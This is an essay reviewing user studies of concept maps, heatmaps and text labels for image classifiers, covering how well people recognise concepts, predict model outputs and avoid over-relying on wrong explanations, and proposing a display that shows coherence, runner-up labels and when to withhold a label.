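In a second task, participants saw four pieces of one concept next to four random pieces from images of the same class. They picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can agree that pieces belong together but disagree about whether they show a part or the whole, and automatic naming methods also confuse the two.

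ACE had an advantage in both tasks because it discards the pieces far from a cluster's centroid before anyone sees them. The scores were also too close to 100% to distinguish good concepts from mediocre ones.

Grobrügge and colleagues gave 41 people a harder task. They highlighted one region of a photograph and showed five concepts from the same class, each represented by example regions. Participants had to choose the concept that the region belonged to, mark the concepts they could recognise, and describe those in one or two words. The researchers then measured how similar the descriptions were:

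| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The paper puts random guessing at 20% and excludes participants who scored below that, which raises the averages slightly. ACE's concepts looked almost perfect in the odd-one-out task, but here people matched them correctly less than half the time. The two studies used different networks and classes, but much of the gap probably comes from the matching task, because concepts from the same class are easy to confuse.

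MCD's results show that asking people whether they recognise a concept isn't enough. People recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched only 31% of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues observed that MCD's concepts for a class look much alike, and people used nearly the same words for different concepts as for a single one.

Participants in these experiments didn't have to work out anything about the network, so a high score can't show that a concept is faithful. HU-MCD and MCD had fairly similar errors on SURF, although people found HU-MCD's regions far easier to match.

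### Predicting the model's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) treats understanding a model as being able to predict it. Its experiments, with 1,150 people, used heatmaps instead of concepts. Participants studied 15 images in three sessions of five, together with the model's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap. After each session they guessed the model's answers for seven new images, shown without heatmaps because a heatmap can give the answer away without helping anyone understand how the model reached it.

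The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, combined over the three sessions. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

| Task | Difficulty for the participant | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | The model decides by the background, such as snow | 1.34 |
| Leaves of two plant families | The difference lies in details such as veins | 1.13 |
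| Kit fox or red fox | The model is wrong about half of the images | 1.00 |

In the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM, a common type of heatmap, correctly predicted 84.1% of the answers after the last session, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. Having something extra to look at didn't help by itself. A control group that saw maps of whatever stood out visually, computed without the model, scored 0.95.

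None of the six heatmap methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing the location is enough when the evidence is snow or grass, but not when it is some property of a fox's ears. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) reports a worse result for ImageNet errors, where people who saw visual explanations were less accurate at guessing which wrong label the model had given.

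This is a good reason to add a phrase to the region, since "pointed ears" would supply the missing information. But the experiment didn't include phrases, and people would learn a wrong rule from a wrong phrase.

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything from an explanation, though six methods are too few to establish that better deletion scores make explanations less useful.

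### How many concepts people can use

Explanations can also consist of words alone. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied lists of named concepts with a weight for each. One list explains the prediction "bedroom" with 37 concepts, including bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and flower (−0.1).

The study recruited 125 people online and gave each of them ten images. Three groups got lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see, and the interface used the ticks to score four possible scenes. A fourth group got no concepts and had to guess the model's answer from ten example images for each scene.

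| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts found, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's answer predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

The researchers chose only images for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's answer. People who ticked every image correctly would therefore have scored 100%, so the shortfall of about 35 points comes from differences between people's ticks and the dataset's labels. A correct explanation can still fail if the reader doesn't find the concept in the picture. A concept map might prevent many of these errors by showing where to look, but this study didn't test one.

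The 4.8-point lead of concepts over example images is weak evidence that concepts work better. Each group had only about 31 people, and individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 30 points.

When participants could choose the length of the explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. Their results support a shorter list, because people took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8 and were no better at predicting the model's output.

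### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting a system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output, and a good explanation should reduce both.

In the most relevant experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

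Averaged over all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. But when the advice was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both a written explanation and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heatmap. The worst cases combined wrong advice with a comparatively correct text, such as one that correctly describes a shadow on the lung that the system has attributed to the wrong disease. In these cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than without an explanation.

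Pairing text with a heatmap worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, meaning that right advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. When the quality didn't match, accuracy with text and a heatmap was 3.9 points lower than with no explanation, but this difference was not quite significant. The benefit for matched explanations remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, though some of the study's other effects did not.

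Participants' preferences were a poor guide. They ranked text alone highest and heatmaps lowest, below even having no explanation. They also judged the system with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

#### Fluent text and wrong answers

Studies of language models mostly agree that text explanations can raise trust in wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people judged systems that answer questions about pictures. Those who received written explanations rated the systems' limited abilities higher than people who received none did. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that trust, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness were negatively correlated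 with how well people did the task. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot replace measuring people's decisions.

Not every study finds this effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither written nor visual explanations significantly changed how well people's reliance on the AI matched whether it was correct.

The tone of an explanation also affects how often people report errors in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one picture each, with a short scenario and an AI system's moral judgement of it. The reasoning behind the judgement either was sound or contained a planted error, and its wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their trust in the system hardly changed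 with the tone.

These averages are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed text, so they appear to include the unflawed texts too. The confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. But it made people less critical without making them feel more trusting, so they would be unlikely to notice its effect on them.

A three-word label contains no argument and may persuade less than a paragraph. But it offers the reader fewer details to check for mistakes, and a noun phrase such as "long feathered ears" gives no sign of doubt.

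### What a phrase does to the region beside it

Readers can catch errors in a phrase or a shaded region by comparing the two. If the phrase is "long feathered ears" but the shading covers the spaniel's muzzle, a reader can see the conflict, even though either one might have seemed reasonable alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted. That research also found that the two explanations can reinforce each other when both are wrong.

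The check works only if the phrase is specific and the reader compares it with the shaded patches, not the whole photograph. It works less well when CLIP selected the phrase using a marked copy of the photograph, because the photograph's main content can influence both CLIP's selection and the reader's judgment.

A phrase can also change how people interpret a scattered map. A map that highlights patches on an ear, a paw and a fence is hard to interpret, but the label "feathered ears" gives the reader a reason to look at the ear and dismiss the other patches as noise. This effect seems likely given the results on fluent text, but none of these experiments used scattered concept maps.

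#### Hiding the stray patches

The largest-region filter makes this problem worse by removing the stray patches. When only the ear is shown, "feathered ears" matches everything the reader can see, because the patches that contradict it are gone.

People often fail to notice what is missing from a text. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those that left out a necessary step. Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read a text without errors. A full map with the wrong phrase is like a text with a contradiction, and filtering the map turns the contradiction into an omission.

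Kayser and colleagues provide more direct evidence that messy heatmaps can be useful, concluding that incoherent ones can help people detect false predictions. When participants correctly rejected the system's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more helpful. This result was exploratory, relied on participants' own ratings, and did not hold when text accompanied the heatmap. The text may have distracted people from errors in the heatmap.

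Showing the full map can also lead people to reject correct advice. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people with heatmaps rejected the advice more often than people with text, which made them 6.6 points less accurate. People could make the same mistake with CLIP, which may classify the spaniel correctly even if k-means produces a scattered cluster. A scattered map is a reason to doubt the label and the cluster, but no study has shown that it is a reason to doubt CLIP's answer. The display should make this distinction clear.

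An experiment could measure the trade-off by showing people either the full map or the filtered one, with either a correct or a wrong label. If 40% of people notice a wrong label with the filtered map and 55% with the full one, about 170 people per group, each judging one wrongly labelled map, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Separate groups would judge correctly labelled maps, to measure how often the stray patches make people reject a good label.

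### A display for one concept

Consider again the cluster with five patches on the ear and three on the grass. Suppose that the ear patches are connected and the grass patches are separate. A display for this concept could contain the following:

| Element | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Full map | All eight patches, with an outline around the largest region |
| Coherence | 5 of 8 patches in the largest region (0.63), 4 pieces in total |
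| Candidate labels | "dog on grass" 0.995, "feathered ears" 0.857, "grass" 0.514 |
| Examples | The same cluster in other photographs, at strong, medium and weak activation |
| Effect on the output | "Cocker spaniel" falls by 0.04 with all patches hidden, 0.04 with only the ear hidden and 0 with only the grass hidden |
| Status of the label | "No label: the patches show different things" |

The display should also show how much the predicted breed's lead over the next breed changes, since a drop in one score alone can't show that CLIP chose the breed because of the ears.

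Nobody appears to have tested this display as a whole. Only the indirect evidence above supports showing the full map. The suggestions to show the effect on the output and to measure each piece separately are based on reasoning.

#### Scores

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for showing people a quality score with an explanation. Participants read an AI system's answer to a question about a picture, along with its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct without seeing the picture. Some also saw a score that combined the share of visual details another model had confirmed with a measure of how well the explanation ruled out other answers. In the main test, with 30 people per group, the score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points. It also worked better than a random number,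 so the improvement wasn't just from people being more careful when they saw a score.

People made much the same decisions when the researchers called the same score "AI confidence". How closely the score tracked the system's actual correctness mattered more than its name, although the comparison behind this finding included only four kinds of score.

Readers will probably treat a coherence score of 0.63 as a 63% chance that the explanation is right, however the display labels it. But a lorry's four wheels would score 0.25 even with a perfect label. The similarity scores have the same problem, since 0.995 for "dog on grass" looks like near certainty.

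A safer design would describe coherence in words, such as "four separate pieces", and use percentages only for measured accuracy. To measure accuracy, someone would check a sample of labels by hand and group them by coherence and by the gap between the two best labels. The display could then show that, for example, 30 of 50 labels in the same group were correct. Results from He and colleagues support using a number that tracks correctness, but it is still unknown whether coherence and label gaps can produce one.

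#### Runner-up labels and examples

Runner-up labels let the reader see when the choice was close, or when different labels suit different parts of the cluster, but the evidence for them is not encouraging. He and colleagues also tried replacing their scores with written descriptions. Descriptions of the visual details another model had confirmed worked about as well as the score or slightly better, but descriptions of which other answers remained plausible lowered accuracy. Their participants couldn't see the picture, though, while a reader with a concept map can compare each label with the patches.

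Examples from other photographs show whether the concept is broader than the label. They resemble the clickable sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. But examples can also mislead people. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), a classifier mistook a tow truck for a cab. All six people who saw no visual explanation rejected the answer, while three of the six who saw similar images from the training data accepted it. This single case was chosen to illustrate the danger, but it supports including weak and medium examples as well as the most convincing ones.

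It may also help to show the map and examples first, ask the reader to write a word for the concept, and only then reveal the label. This would be a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's suggestion. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), such designs have reduced over-reliance but often made tools less usable and less satisfying. They are therefore better suited to auditing a few important concepts than to everyday use.

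### When to give no label

HU-MCD's concepts were the easiest to recognise in that study, but participants still couldn't recognise about a third of them. A system that always prints the nearest phrase will therefore name many concepts that people can't identify.

A softer alternative is to hedge the labels, as in "possibly feathered ears". *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which expressions of uncertainty made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the hedged texts did only slightly better than the neutral ones, with overlapping margins of error. If every label were hedged, readers also couldn't tell from the hedging which ones to doubt.

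There is less evidence for withholding a label entirely. He et al. suggest that systems could learn when to suppress explanations, but leave this to future research. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to counter under-reliance without encouraging blind agreement. A rule for concept labels should instead depend on whether the label is likely to be right.

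There is good reason to withhold a label if it doesn't predict which new images activate the concept, if parts of the cluster get different labels when named separately, as in the mixed cluster of ear and grass, or if people who see only the patches can't find a phrase that fits. Low coherence alone shouldn't be the reason, because that rule would also remove the names of wheels, eyes and birds in a flock.

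The benefit depends on how well such a rule separates right labels from wrong ones. Benou and Riklin Raviv's better method named 45% of object parts correctly. Suppose a rule withheld 40 of the 55 wrong labels in every 100, along with 10 of the 45 correct ones. Of the 50 labels left, 35 would be correct, so accuracy would rise from 45% to 70%. The other 15 would still be wrong, and readers may trust the remaining labels more because they have seen the system withhold others. The display should therefore state the measured error rate of the labels it shows.
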